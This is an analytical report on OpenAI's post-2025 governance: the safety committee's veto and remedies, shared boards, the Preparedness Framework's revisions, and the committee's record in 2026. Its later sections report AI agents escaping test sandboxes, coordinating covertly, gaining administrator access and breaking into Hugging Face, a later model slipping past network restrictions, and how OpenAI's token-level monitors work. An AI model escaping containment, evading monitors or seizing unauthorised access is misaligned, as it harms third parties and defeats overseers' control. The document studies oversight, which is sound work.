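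### If management dropped a safeguard

A veto works best before anyone has changed anything. Suppose OpenAI's management wanted to switch off a toxic-chemicals filter like Larkfield's. On a natural reading of clause 9, this is an action relating to safety and security, so management would have to ask the SSC first. If the SSC refused, the filter would stay on.

If management did not ask, the committee would have to find out for itself. Kolter receives the information that goes to the PBC's directors, but this does not help if management tells them nothing either. As an observer, he also lacks the directors' statutory right to inspect the PBC's records, but committee members who sit on both boards have it.

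Clause 13 gives the Foundation another way to investigate. The PBC must provide, free of charge, whatever access to employees, research and models the Foundation reasonably needs for its mission. If the two organisations disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides. The Foundation could ask for an engineer to check whether the filter was running.

Once the SSC knew the filter was off, it could use clause 11 to require management to restore it. The clause matters because a right to approve new actions does not by itself include a right to reverse old ones. If management had switched off the filter without the required approval, the committee could also argue that this had been a breach of contract from the start.

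If management still refused, the SSC could turn to the PBC's board, which can give management a direct order and must also consider only the mission. Or the Foundation could sue the PBC under the contract, but this would be slow, and most of the people deciding whether to sue would also be directors of the PBC.

The remaining option is to dismiss the chief executive, which the restructuring made harder. Shopifreaks' *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025* (2026) relays an analysis by Schizer, the nonprofit expert whom Musk's lawyers hired. He found that dismissal now takes two thirds of the PBC directors who are not employees, where a simple majority of the nonprofit's board used to be enough. By late 2026 the PBC's board appeared to have nine members, all but Altman from outside the company. Six of the eight outside directors would have to vote for dismissal, so three could block it.

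The Foundation could get around those three by replacing PBC directors. It has eleven directors, so six votes would be enough at a full meeting, unless its bylaws require more. Suppose Kolter, the other nonprofit-only director and four of the directors who sit on both boards wanted to dismiss Altman. At the PBC, those four would have only four of the eight votes, and they would need six. But all six could vote, as Foundation directors, to replace two of the PBC directors who opposed the dismissal with two who supported it, which would provide the missing votes.

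So the Foundation can legally enforce an order even if the chief executive ignores it. To do so, several directors would have to vote colleagues off a board they also sit on, knowing that most of the directors who dismissed Altman in 2023 soon lost their own seats.

### Undefined terms and unpublished documents

How often the SSC could act in this way depends on what counts as "safety and security". The PBC's certificate does not define the term, as Aguilar and Bracy complain. It clearly covers a filter against chemical weapons. It is less clear whether it covers closing a safety research team, as OpenAI did twice in 2024, or lobbying against a safety law. Not For Private Gain objected that the duty to consider only the mission does not clearly extend to lobbying.

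Clause 8 says the duty covers everything the SSC's members do in that role. The committee can therefore bring a disputed subject under the duty, at least for its own votes, by taking it up. Its chair, Kolter, also reads the term broadly. *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel* (O'Brien, 2025) reports his view that the committee deals with "the entire swath of safety and security issues", from bioweapons to the effect of chatbots on people's mental health. But another chair could read the term more narrowly without any change to the agreement.

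The contract behind the approval right is also unpublished. It must be "consistent with current practice prior to the Recapitalization", and the public does not know what that practice was. If management used to bring only major releases to the SSC, it could argue that a change to a filter on an existing model never needed approval. The wording also leaves room for dispute about training and internal use. Clause 9 gives the SSC oversight of development as well as deployment, but the only drastic measure named in clause 11 is halting a release. To stop a training run, the committee would have to rely on the general phrase "mitigation measures".

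California's Attorney General is better informed than the public, because OpenAI must send him the contract and any important amendment. The Foundation must also notify him before it materially changes the SSC's authority. It would therefore be risky for OpenAI to quietly weaken the committee's formal authority, but no notice is required if the committee stops using its powers.

Kolter told O'Brien that the agreements largely confirmed powers the SSC already had. He described one of them as the ability to "request delays of model releases until certain mitigations are met", though the MOU uses the stronger word "require". His choice of one word in an interview is weak evidence of how much power the committee has, but the contract is unpublished and there is little better evidence. He would not say whether the committee had ever halted a release, because its proceedings are confidential. The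 committee's conduct during the incidents of 2026, covered in a later section, has since provided more evidence.

### Nine people on both boards

The Foundation supervises the PBC, but the two organisations have almost the same directors.

| Date | Foundation directors | Also on the PBC's board | Only on the Foundation's board |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 8 | 7 | Kolter |
| July 2026 | 10 | 9 | Kolter |
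| September 2026 | 11 | 9 | Kolter, Paul Christiano |

The two directors who joined OpenAI's board in July 2026 were David Vélez, of the digital bank Nubank, and Robin Vince, of the bank BNY. In *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*, Dina (2026) linked their arrival to the company's plans to go public.

Christiano led OpenAI's research on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend) from 2017 to 2021, founded a nonprofit research centre in the same field, and later tested advanced models for the US government. The OpenAI Foundation also put him on the SSC and made him a non-voting observer at the PBC. If the four earlier members remain, the committee now has five members, and Kolter and Christiano need one vote from a director who also sits on the PBC's board to form a majority.

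His appointment on 9 September 2026 came seven weeks before the one-year deadline for a second nonprofit-only director. It clearly met Delaware's condition, which requires at least two Foundation directors, including the SSC's chair, who do not serve on the PBC's board. But under clause 14 of California's MOU, one "current NFP [nonprofit] director" besides the chair will serve only on the nonprofit's board. Read literally, this meant someone who was already a director in October 2025. OpenAI's *Our structure* seemed to support that reading, since it said that a second Foundation director would "transition" to the nonprofit's board alone.

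No existing director made that move. If one had, with no other changes, two of eight directors would have been off the PBC's board, compared with two of eleven now. *OpenAI Report Card*, a review by campaigners critical of the company, published about a year after the deal, accepts that Christiano's appointment met the requirement by the deadline but calls it the bare minimum. Not For Private Gain had asked for a new director with relevant expertise, and Christiano has more of it than any of the directors who might have transferred. His appointment seems to serve the clause's purpose better than it fits the wording.

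OpenAI defends the overlap as a way "to avoid fragmented governance". This argument has some merit, because the 2023 directors' main complaint was that they did not know what was happening in the company. People who attend the PBC's board meetings and can inspect its records should know more than a separate board of charity trustees would. But they also supervise themselves, so when the PBC's board approves a risky launch, the Foundation's power to replace that board belongs mostly to people who just voted for the launch.

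Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation, whose coalition opposed the deal, told CalMatters that she saw "a bazillion conflicts of interest" (LAist, *OpenAI just cut a deal with California*). Steven Adler, who once led a product safety team at OpenAI, also told CalMatters that the SSC needed more independence. Robert Bartlett, a Stanford law professor, thought the deal envisaged a "pretty active role" for the committee, but said its value would depend on who its members were, how active they were and how they were connected to OpenAI. The company did not respond when CalMatters asked what would protect the OpenAI Foundation's independence.

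Not For Private Gain called the outcome a substantial improvement on the original plan but worse than the structure it replaced. If the directors who sat on both boards were loyal mainly to the PBC, it wrote, the Foundation's power to appoint and dismiss directors would be "effectively meaningless". The power would mostly strengthen those directors against large shareholders such as Microsoft. The Financial Times had reported in February 2025 that OpenAI was considering such powers to fend off a takeover by Musk.

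The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) quotes Robert Weissman of the campaign group Public Citizen calling the nonprofit's control "illusory", because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the for-profit. He overlooks the nonprofit board's attempt to do so in November 2023, when it fired Sam Altman as CEO, but this does little to weaken his argument because Altman was reinstated within days.

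The Foundation's financial interest could influence directors who have no other conflict. Its 26% stake was worth about $130 billion in October 2025, and the Foundation also holds a warrant that entitles it to more shares if the PBC's share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. Not For Private Gain warned that this interest could bias the SSC towards speed. Clause 8 forbids directors to weigh shareholders' returns in a safety decision, but the Foundation pays for its charitable work from its stake, so a director could come to see a higher share price as part of the mission.

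Some directors also have their own business interests. *OpenAI Report Card* cites trial documents showing that D'Angelo, a member of the SSC, held shares in the chipmaker Cerebras when OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with it. Clause 15 requires most of the PBC's directors to be independent, but the PBC's own board decides who qualifies. Directors who serve on both boards must also take annual training in their separate duties, which may help them notice a conflict of interest but cannot remove it. The PBC's chief compliance officer gives this training with outside lawyers.

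The SSC's members are part-time, and *Not For Private Gain* argued that they could not supervise a company of thousands without full-time staff and outside experts. *OpenAI Report Card* treats such staffing as an MOU requirement, but no clause requires it. Clause 13 usefully lets the Foundation ask for the PBC's employees, though they may be reluctant to report on their own managers. In March 2026 the Foundation was still planning to recruit an executive director to oversee its grants, according to WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026). Brian Mittendorf, a scholar of nonprofits at Ohio State University, told the reporters that people tend to focus on the money, but he thought it just as important to ask whether OpenAI's product was serving humanity as intended.

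The attorneys general have answered these criticisms by pointing to the concessions they won and promising to keep watching. In the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025), Bonta said the concessions his office won ensured that safety would come first. Jennings said the new structure "requires primacy for safety and security", and she has warned that she is willing to go to court. Both can act against Foundation directors who neglect their duty. Neither attorney general sits in on the SSC's decisions, and the regular meetings under the MOU are with a different Foundation committee and the PBC's senior staff.

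### Other shareholders and the Class N shares

Clause 2 gives the Foundation the "sole" power to appoint the PBC's directors, but does not call its power to remove them "sole". Not For Private Gain found the reason in the PBC's certificate, which also lets shareholders remove directors by a two-thirds vote. Shareholders other than the Foundation cannot remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months. OpenAI's page says the Foundation "can replace directors at any time" but does not mention the shareholders' power to remove them.

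That power was hard to use at first. If every share carries one vote and the Foundation votes its 26% against a removal, the other shareholders need about 90% of the remaining shares, which they cannot reach without Microsoft. On a board of nine, they could remove at most three directors in a year, and the Foundation would choose the replacements. Investors could still remove a director they thought cared too much about safety, which could deter other directors from pressing safety concerns.

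The protection weakens as the Foundation's stake shrinks, because its ordinary shares help block such a vote. OpenAI raised $122 billion from investors in March 2026 and more in November, which has probably reduced the Foundation's percentage. If the Foundation sold all its ordinary shares, it would still appoint every director, but other shareholders could remove up to three a year with two thirds of the votes and no opposition from the Foundation.

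The Foundation can also give up its Class N shares, and clause 2 leaves that decision to its board. Clause 19 requires 21 days' notice before the Foundation consents to a change of control. The clause does not mention giving up the shares, but doing so would almost certainly count as such a change. The Attorney General can hire experts at the Foundation's expense, and the 21 days do not begin until the notice is complete. Even so, three weeks is short compared with the year that both states spent on the restructuring. He would then have to persuade a court to stop the change, because the MOU gives him no veto.

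Without the Class N shares, the Foundation would lose its control over the PBC's board and its right to block changes to the certificate, including the rule that only the mission counts in safety decisions. The SSC's approval right might survive, because it comes from a contract and clause 9 does not tie it to the shares. But if management then ignored the committee, the Foundation could only sue, because it could no longer replace the directors who allowed this.

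A stock market listing would not end the arrangement by itself. The MOU has no expiry date, and neither side can terminate it without the other's written consent. OpenAI has not made public its plans for the Class N shares after a listing. In June, Eadicicco and Duffy (2026) reported in *OpenAI files for IPO* that the company had filed its plans confidentially and had not settled the timing. In September Altman ruled out a listing in 2026, according to SmartAsset's *OpenAI Stock IPO*.

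Aguilar and Bracy's coalition has asked the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates share offerings, to make OpenAI fully disclose the risks of its structure. The company will have to publish its filing at least 15 days before it starts presenting the shares to investors. OpenAI may also have to publish the contract with the SSC if it counts as material to investors.

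## OpenAI's Preparedness Framework: who can loosen or tighten it

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) can require stricter safeguards than the company's Preparedness Framework does. But management applies the framework day to day and can also rewrite it.

The current version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (version 2, dated 15 April 2025) covers only "severe harm", which it defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. It tracks three kinds of capability that could lead to such harm: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (speeding up AI research).

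Each risk category has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model at the High level makes an existing danger much worse, for instance by helping a novice produce a known biological weapon. A model at the Critical level creates a new kind of danger, such as finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended computer systems without human help. High models need adequate safeguards before release, and Critical models also need them during development.

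### From test results to a decision

Before a release, staff run automated tests and compile the results in a Capabilities Report. The report goes to the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), which is made up of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company. The SAG uses the test scores and its own judgment to decide whether the model has crossed a threshold, or asks for deeper testing first.

If the model has crossed a threshold, staff write a Safeguards Report describing the ways the model could cause severe harm, the safeguard against each, how well those safeguards work and what risk remains. The SAG can then ask for more evidence, or it can recommend release, a narrower release or stronger safeguards.

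The Safety Advisory Group (SAG) sends its recommendation to "OpenAI Leadership", which the framework defines as the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates. That person makes the final decision and can accept the remaining risk against the SAG's advice or decide without the SAG, which explicitly has no power to "filibuster". The SAG therefore cannot stop a release by itself. Leadership also appoints the SAG's members for one-year terms and chooses its chair, who has the final say within the group.

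The SSC has "visibility" into the process, can review decisions and can require reports from management. Where necessary, "the Board" may reverse a decision or order a different course. OpenAI had one governing board when it wrote this but has had two since October 2025, so it is unclear which one "the Board" now refers to. This may not matter much, because the PBC's board can give management orders anyway, and the SSC can require safeguards itself. But the framework does not require a vote by any director before a release. If the SSC must approve releases in advance, that duty comes from its unpublished contract with the PBC.

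The SAG also reviews proposed amendments to the framework and makes a recommendation, and the chief executive or a delegate decides. The chief executive can therefore change the rules that govern his own decisions, and the framework doesn't require a board vote to loosen or tighten them. The directors can reverse an amendment afterwards. The SSC's contract may also give it a say beforehand, since changing the company's main safety rules looks very much like an action "relating to safety and security".

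### What OpenAI changed in 2025

OpenAI adopted the first version of its Preparedness Framework on 18 December 2023, less than a month after Altman's return. AGORA's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, an entry in an archive of AI laws and policies, summarises it as limiting the deployment or development of models according to their risk.

| Subject | December 2023 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
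| Persuasion | Tracked | Removed, left to other policies |
| Nuclear and radiological | Tracked | A "Research Category" |
| Autonomy | One tracked category | Self-improvement tracked; long-range autonomy and self-replication are Research Categories |
| Risk levels | Low, medium, high, critical | High and Critical |
| Safety drills | Included | "Deprioritized" in favour of continuous attack testing |
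| Evidence for the SAG | Regular reports from the Preparedness team | Capabilities Reports and Safeguards Reports |

Research Categories are areas that OpenAI studies but has not yet set thresholds for. The new ones included "sandbagging", in which a model performs differently in tests than in real use, and a model's ability to undermine its own safeguards.

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) described the update as a sharper focus on the risks that matter most, with stronger requirements and clearer guidance. OpenAI moved nuclear weapons out of the tracked group partly because the essential knowledge is classified, so it cannot fully study the risk on its own. It argued that many of the problems with persuasion need society-wide solutions and that the harm did not fit its definition of severe. It kept its ban on using its products for political campaigning and continued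 to investigate influence operations.

Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, the day after the removal, that OpenAI no longer saw mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger thezvi called OpenAI's reasoning "entirely unpersuasive" and quoted the old Critical threshold, which described a model that could persuade almost anyone to act on a belief. It is hard to see why such a model could not cause severe harm. OpenAI has a better case for not tracking weaker forms of persuasion, because their effects are hard to measure before release.

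Another review, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, found the new version clearer about how tests and safeguards fit together, and much better on the risk that a model misbehaves while OpenAI uses it internally. But it concluded that the framework "isn't much of a commitment", because the sections on safeguards don't specify how sure OpenAI must be that the safeguards work. Safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and management could later accept weaker evidence of this without changing the text.

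Version 2 also lets OpenAI lower its own requirements in an area where a rival has released a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI may do this only if it has rigorously confirmed what the rival did and judges that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also acknowledge the change publicly, stay more protective than the rival, and share information to support its claim that it is more protective.

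The argument for this clause is that OpenAI's safeguards prevent less harm once people can get the same dangerous help elsewhere. But if a rival has almost no safeguards, OpenAI could remain more protective with very few of its own. The duty to announce the change is probably the most useful condition, since it gives directors and outsiders a chance to object. However, the SAG may also consider rivals' models when it judges whether a single release is safe enough, and the framework does not require OpenAI to acknowledge this publicly.

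### The second framework

On 28 May 2026 OpenAI published a separate document for regulators, the *Frontier Governance Framework*. According to OpenAI (2026), the document applies relevant parts of the Preparedness Framework to new legal requirements, including California's SB 53 and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, and the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation". The *Frontier Governance Framework* is OpenAI's official compliance document under the California law, so breaking it can lead to penalties.

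In its September review of OpenAI's compliance with the restructuring agreements, Not For Private Gain (2026) called the new document a "narrower, weaker version" of the old one and a sign that OpenAI was retreating from its commitments. The campaign gave four examples.

| Subject | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework | Does the criticism hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical models | Halt development until OpenAI has specified safeguards | No such halt | Yes |
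| Outside testing | OpenAI "will work with" third parties if it thinks a release warrants this and testing is feasible | OpenAI "may" seek outside input | Partly: OpenAI has wide discretion under both |
| The SAG | Assesses thresholds and safeguards | Makes recommendations; refers readers to the older document for details | Partly |
| Models used only inside OpenAI | Covers significant new agents and requires safeguards for Critical models during development | Covers them only in some cases, for the risk that they evade oversight | Yes |

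The new document is broader than the older framework in some respects. It applies to risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident, a far lower threshold than the older framework's. It also covers "harmful manipulation", including influence operations and election interference, much of which OpenAI had stopped covering a year earlier when it dropped persuasion as a category. But it sets no risk tiers for manipulation, and OpenAI describes its approach as exploratory.

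The document OpenAI wrote for regulators can fairly be called weaker than the Preparedness Framework on what happens when a model becomes very dangerous. Its highest tier for cyberattacks repeats the older definition of Critical almost word for word but leaves out the order to halt development. OpenAI did not cancel that order by publishing the second document, because the Preparedness Framework stayed in force. But this leaves OpenAI's strictest promise in the document that management can amend most freely. A company that can be penalised for breaking a promise has an obvious reason to promise regulators only what the law requires.

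The Frontier Governance Framework has a better amendment process than the Preparedness Framework. The SAG, several senior officers and executive leadership can propose changes, and OpenAI's legal department oversees the process. Management must present material updates to the SSC and to the board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary "for oversight", though the text contains no mention of a vote. Management must also publish the changes and the reasons for them within 30 days, while the Preparedness Framework has no equivalent deadline.

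### A Critical model without Critical safeguards

Version 2 did not specify the safeguards for Critical models. OpenAI had no such models in April 2025 and expected to update the framework before it had one. Until it had specified adequate safeguards, OpenAI was to halt further development of any model that reached the Critical level.

OpenAI had not yet updated its April 2025 framework when it determined, on 7 August 2026, that Astra, an unreleased model, might have reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. In its September review, Not For Private Gain pointed out that OpenAI had since formally designated Astra as Critical, restarted its largest training run and announced plans to release Astra soon, all under the April 2025 version. The campaign argued that OpenAI was improvising safeguards as it needed them instead of drawing on standards written in advance.

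It is less clear whether OpenAI broke its own rule. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes strict new security requirements for work on Astra. Some training and testing met them, while a significant number of other tasks remained paused. If those requirements count as the missing safeguards, OpenAI could lift the halt for any work that met them. Version 2 does not require OpenAI to put the safeguards in the framework, and it says only that OpenAI expected to make the earlier update. In effect, management could end the halt by writing a standard and deciding it was good enough, unless the directors stepped in.

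### The rewrite

OpenAI announced on 18 August that it would revise the framework, citing the evidence about Astra and a July incident in which its AI agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. It wanted an approach that went beyond the existing framework and covered training as well as release. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) noted that most of the framework dated from 2023.

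OpenAI had already tightened its practices with a new monitoring system, which it requires for reinforcement learning (training by trial and error with rewards) and for tests in which its more capable models use tools. Detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every token (a word or piece of a word) and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. The most serious alarms page the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the training or test if they cannot rule out a real problem within 30 minutes.

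The monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it covers. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that escaped, because it had underestimated what the model could do.

Management introduced these guardrails by ordinary decision, without waiting for a new framework. That was sensible in an emergency, but it means management could also remove them without amending the framework, and their cost gives it a reason to do so. OpenAI has described the guardrails publicly, so dropping them would be embarrassing if it became known.

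In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed another requirement, that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any reinforcement-learning run on the most advanced models. Ideally these would be "safety cases", the evidence-based arguments that engineers in industries such as aviation use to show that a system is safe enough. OpenAI called this an aspiration and said it was working on a framework to codify the practice.

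*Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that OpenAI had introduced safety cases by 18 November. A model must now pass a safety review before it moves from research to use by employees, and another before release to customers. The post adds that these decisions "may be reviewed" with the SAG and overseen by the SSC. Version 2 of the framework requires the SAG to review every release it covers, so "may" would loosen the rule if OpenAI meant it literally. But the wording may just be careless, or it may refer to earlier stages that never had to go to the SAG.

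A new version of the framework would settle the question, but OpenAI does not appear to have published one by that date, three months after it announced the rewrite. Version 2 calls for a review at least once a year but only a "potential" update, so OpenAI could have complied without changing the text. As Not For Private Gain observed, the document still does not mention the PBC or the SSC's power to halt a release.

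### The Preparedness team

The first version of the framework, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, assigned the Preparedness team to research and test for dangerous capabilities, maintain the framework and report regularly to the Safety Advisory Group (SAG). Version 2 mentions only "our team".

In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the Preparedness team at the end of July, and it did not withdraw the story after OpenAI denied it. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, repeated the report and then added the denial. OpenAI said the team still existed and that its research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety.

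According to both accounts, senior staff within existing teams had taken responsibility for areas such as biology and cybersecurity, so part of the dispute is whether that arrangement still amounts to one team. Constantin was concerned that no single team now saw the risks as a whole. The SAG should still see them that way, since it receives the reports on every tracked category, but it depends on other employees to write those reports. Version 2 gives no duties to a named team, so OpenAI could reorganise the work without amending the framework.

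### Putting persuasion back

Directors who thought OpenAI had been wrong to drop persuasion could ask management to restore it through the normal process, in which the SAG makes a recommendation and Altman or his delegate decides. If management declined, the PBC's board could order the change by majority vote, which would take five votes at a full meeting of nine under the default rules.

The SSC has a more indirect route. Whether it can rewrite the framework depends on its unpublished contract, but three of its five members could block a release until OpenAI had tested how well the model manipulates people. Management would struggle to argue that manipulation falls outside "safety and security" when OpenAI's own Frontier Governance Framework lists it as a systemic risk. The SSC would have to repeat the demand for each new model unless management agreed to make it a standing rule.

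OpenAI could put persuasion back in the framework's text faster than it could restore a working guardrail. Persuasion could become a Research Category fairly easily, because these categories don't have to fully meet the definition of severe harm, but that would commit OpenAI mainly to more research. To track persuasion again, OpenAI would have to accept that it could cause severe harm, or relax that requirement. It would also need thresholds and reliable tests, and in May 2026 it was still in the early stages of working out how to assess manipulation.

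Outsiders would probably learn of a formal amendment, because OpenAI has published both versions of the framework. They would also begin to see persuasion results at major releases, because OpenAI promises to disclose its evaluations for each tracked category, though it may redact them. If the directors instead added a stricter rule on manipulation to the Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI would have to publish any material change within 30 days. The SSC's proceedings are confidential, so it could make a private demand and later drop it without the public finding out. Employees can ask for a summary of test results and the SAG's recommendations, but the public cannot.

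OpenAI's new outside assessors may not notice either, because none of their assignments is about persuasion or changes to the framework. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* lists the assignments, which were announced in November 2026. Apollo Research will look for models that covertly work against their developers, METR will examine alignment and monitoring, Transluce will check OpenAI's alignment tests, and Goodfire will analyse models during training.

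Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told reporters that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). If an employee who is not on OpenAI's approved list contacts Apollo's assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the arrangement over time.

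## OpenAI's safety committee during the incidents of 2026

In a 2025 interview, Zico Kolter, who chairs OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC), would not say whether the committee had ever held back a model. He partly answered the question on 12 May 2026, when he testified in *Musk v. Altman*. Not For Private Gain quotes him from the transcript as saying that there were "two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". He added that the committee had also delayed models on many other occasions by asking for information or more data before its final review. He said that nobody had pushed back.

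Kolter had an interest in making his committee look useful, but he was testifying in a case where the other side had reason to expose any false statement. Not For Private Gain, which is usually critical of OpenAI, called the testimony encouraging but could not establish when or why the committee had acted. Some or all of the delays may have occurred before the October 2025 restructuring, when the SSC was still part of the board that ran the whole company.

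Kolter said "requested", as he had in the interview, although the MOU lets the committee require safeguards and halt a release. Even before the MOU, OpenAI (2025) had written in an update for the Paris AI summit that the SSC "has the authority to delay a release until safety concerns are resolved". A chair who can insist will often ask first, so the difference between requesting and requiring would matter only if management refused, which by Kolter's account it had not done by May 2026. His testimony is therefore good evidence that management goes along with the committee's requests, but not evidence of what would happen if management refused one.

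### The Hugging Face incident

All the interventions Kolter described concerned models awaiting release, but OpenAI's worst safety failure of 2026 happened during testing. The company was measuring how well several models, including one built only for internal research, could find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems. The models worked as agents, able to take actions by themselves. They ran inside "sandboxes", isolated environments that were supposed to keep them off the internet. To see how far the models could go, OpenAI had switched off the safeguards it uses in its products, which left the sandboxes as the main guardrail.

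The agents escaped, coordinated with one another and broke into Hugging Face. Not For Private Gain reconstructed much of the sequence. Other dates come from two news reports on OpenAI's technical account of 26 August: Metz and Stone's *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* and Avcioglu's (2026) *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach ‘warning shot’ over autonomous AI agents*.

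| Date in 2026 | What happened | What OpenAI's staff did |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | Agents in separate tests began exchanging messages | A team noticed that month but did not grasp what it meant |
| 26 May | Agents had reached the open internet | An internal team noticed |
| 27 June | Suspicious activity continued | Responders traced it to the cyber evaluation and advised that stopping the test "was not required" |
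| 4 July | Agents crashed an internal server | Staff repaired it, which wiped the agents' message board |
| 7 July | Cyber evaluations resumed | Staff restarted them, and the agents soon found another way to communicate |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face and copied private code | Nobody noticed |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed the attack | Nobody had yet connected it with OpenAI's tests |
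| 19–21 July | OpenAI detected the activity, told Hugging Face the next day and the public the day after | |

About 700 of roughly 1,200 agents took part in the attack. They also gained administrator access to some of OpenAI's own research systems.

The agents had reached the internet at least 46 days before the break-in began. OpenAI conceded in its technical account that, in hindsight, some early signals could have prompted an earlier response. An employee told Time magazine that "related incidents have been happening for a while". OpenAI had published a post in March about how it monitored its internal coding agents, but it later acknowledged that the monitors that read a model's reasoning had not run on these tests.

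The decision of 27 June reveals the most about oversight. Incident responders had made the right connection two weeks before the attack, and they judged that the test could continue. This may have been a mistake that directors would have made too, since few people had seen agents behave like this. But a safety committee exists partly to give a second opinion on such judgments, and it can do so only if someone asks.

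Not For Private Gain does not establish whether anyone told the SSC about the earlier escapes. The committee may have known and let the tests continue, in which case it misjudged the danger along with the staff, or it may have lacked the information when it most needed it. The second seems more likely, because people who see no need to stop a test have little reason to alert a committee of directors, but this is a guess.

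The reports that the committee was supposed to receive may not have alerted it to a faulty sandbox. In September 2024, OpenAI promised the committee regular technical assessments of current and future models, reports on how models behaved after release, and regular contact with the safety and security teams. A sandbox fault does not clearly belong in either the assessments or the reports, but someone from the security team could still have raised it in conversation.

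Even if the committee had known, it could not have used its clearest power, because there was no release to halt. It would have had to use its more general right to require "mitigation measures", for example by ordering staff to run the monitors during every test or to pause the evaluations until they had secured the sandboxes. Either order would have been reasonable in June and could plausibly have prevented the attack.

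The SSC appears in the public record of the incident only after the event. Shah (2026), in *OpenAI rogue agent cyberattack prompts Hugging Face CEO to demand transparency*, quoted an OpenAI spokesperson as saying that the company was conducting its review with outside advisers and "with oversight from our Safety and Security Committee". Not For Private Gain agreed that the committee's oversight was appropriate, but it put the directors in an awkward position, because one thing worth reviewing was whether they had supervised the tests properly. The outside investigators, METR and Redwood Research, studied the agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration. OpenAI's own account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), concentrates on sandboxes, monitoring and why the agents misbehaved.

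*The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident Demands Urgent Congressional Oversight* (Branch, 2026), an opinion piece written nine days after the disclosure, called the incident a foreseeable governance failure. Branch argued that OpenAI had chosen the model, the test and which safeguards to omit, and that these choices had "presumably landed on Altman's desk". The later timeline supports his claim that the failure was foreseeable, but it casts doubt on his presumption about Altman, since the responders made the only recorded decision to carry on. A board that relies on the chief executive for its information will not learn of such decisions if they never reach the chief executive.

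### Pauses, restarts and releases

After July, OpenAI repeatedly slowed or stopped its own work. The company or its managers announced each of the main decisions.

| Decision in 2026 | Who is on record | What is unknown about the SSC |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August: pause work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls | OpenAI, as a company | Whether it heard beforehand |
| August: two-week pause of some training, with the largest run on hold | OpenAI and its research managers | Whether it asked for the pause |
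| 28 August: restart the largest run | OpenAI, as a company | Whether it approved |
| September: designate Astra as Critical, then release it | OpenAI, as a company | Whether it voted or set conditions |
| After 20 September: halt training and testing of the most capable models | OpenAI, and later Altman and Brockman by name | Whether it asked for the halt or approved the restart |
| 28 September: shelve GPT-6.1 Astra | The head of safety systems | Whether it had objected to a release |

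OpenAI took the August measures in response to the attack and the early evidence about Astra. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* describes the halt to Astra work on 7 August and the broader measures OpenAI announced on 18 August. For two weeks the company stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) adds that OpenAI had also stopped its frontier models from running in research clusters where they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It later restored a narrower, more secure route and checked individual tasks before letting them resume.

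OpenAI wrote that these decisions meant "significant costs and delays" to its most advanced research. Amelia Glaese, its vice president of research and safety, said that people could not proceed with their work until the new requirements were met, as quoted in Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*. The chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who like Glaese works for management, also spoke in support of the changes.

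Management paused training, a step the MOU does not expressly let the SSC take. Management could also end the pauses itself. OpenAI restarted its largest run on 28 August, two days after it published the technical account of the attack, and designated Astra as Critical on 1 September. It released the model as GPT-6 Astra within days.

On a natural reading of the MOU, both the restart and the release were safety decisions that needed the SSC's approval. If the committee approved them, it accepted safeguards that OpenAI was still working out. The committee may have had good reasons, since the new security controls and monitoring were real and Kolter has the expertise to judge them. If nobody asked the committee, the unpublished contract behind its approval right covers less than the MOU suggests.

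Another failure followed on 20 September, when a research model in training got past OpenAI's network restrictions and gained limited access to the internet. *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that training and evaluation of OpenAI's most capable models then stopped for 11 days. According to Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*, a 30 November essay credited to Altman, Brockman and OpenAI described the halt as the company's own decision, made although it put OpenAI at a real competitive disadvantage and without knowing whether rivals followed comparable standards.

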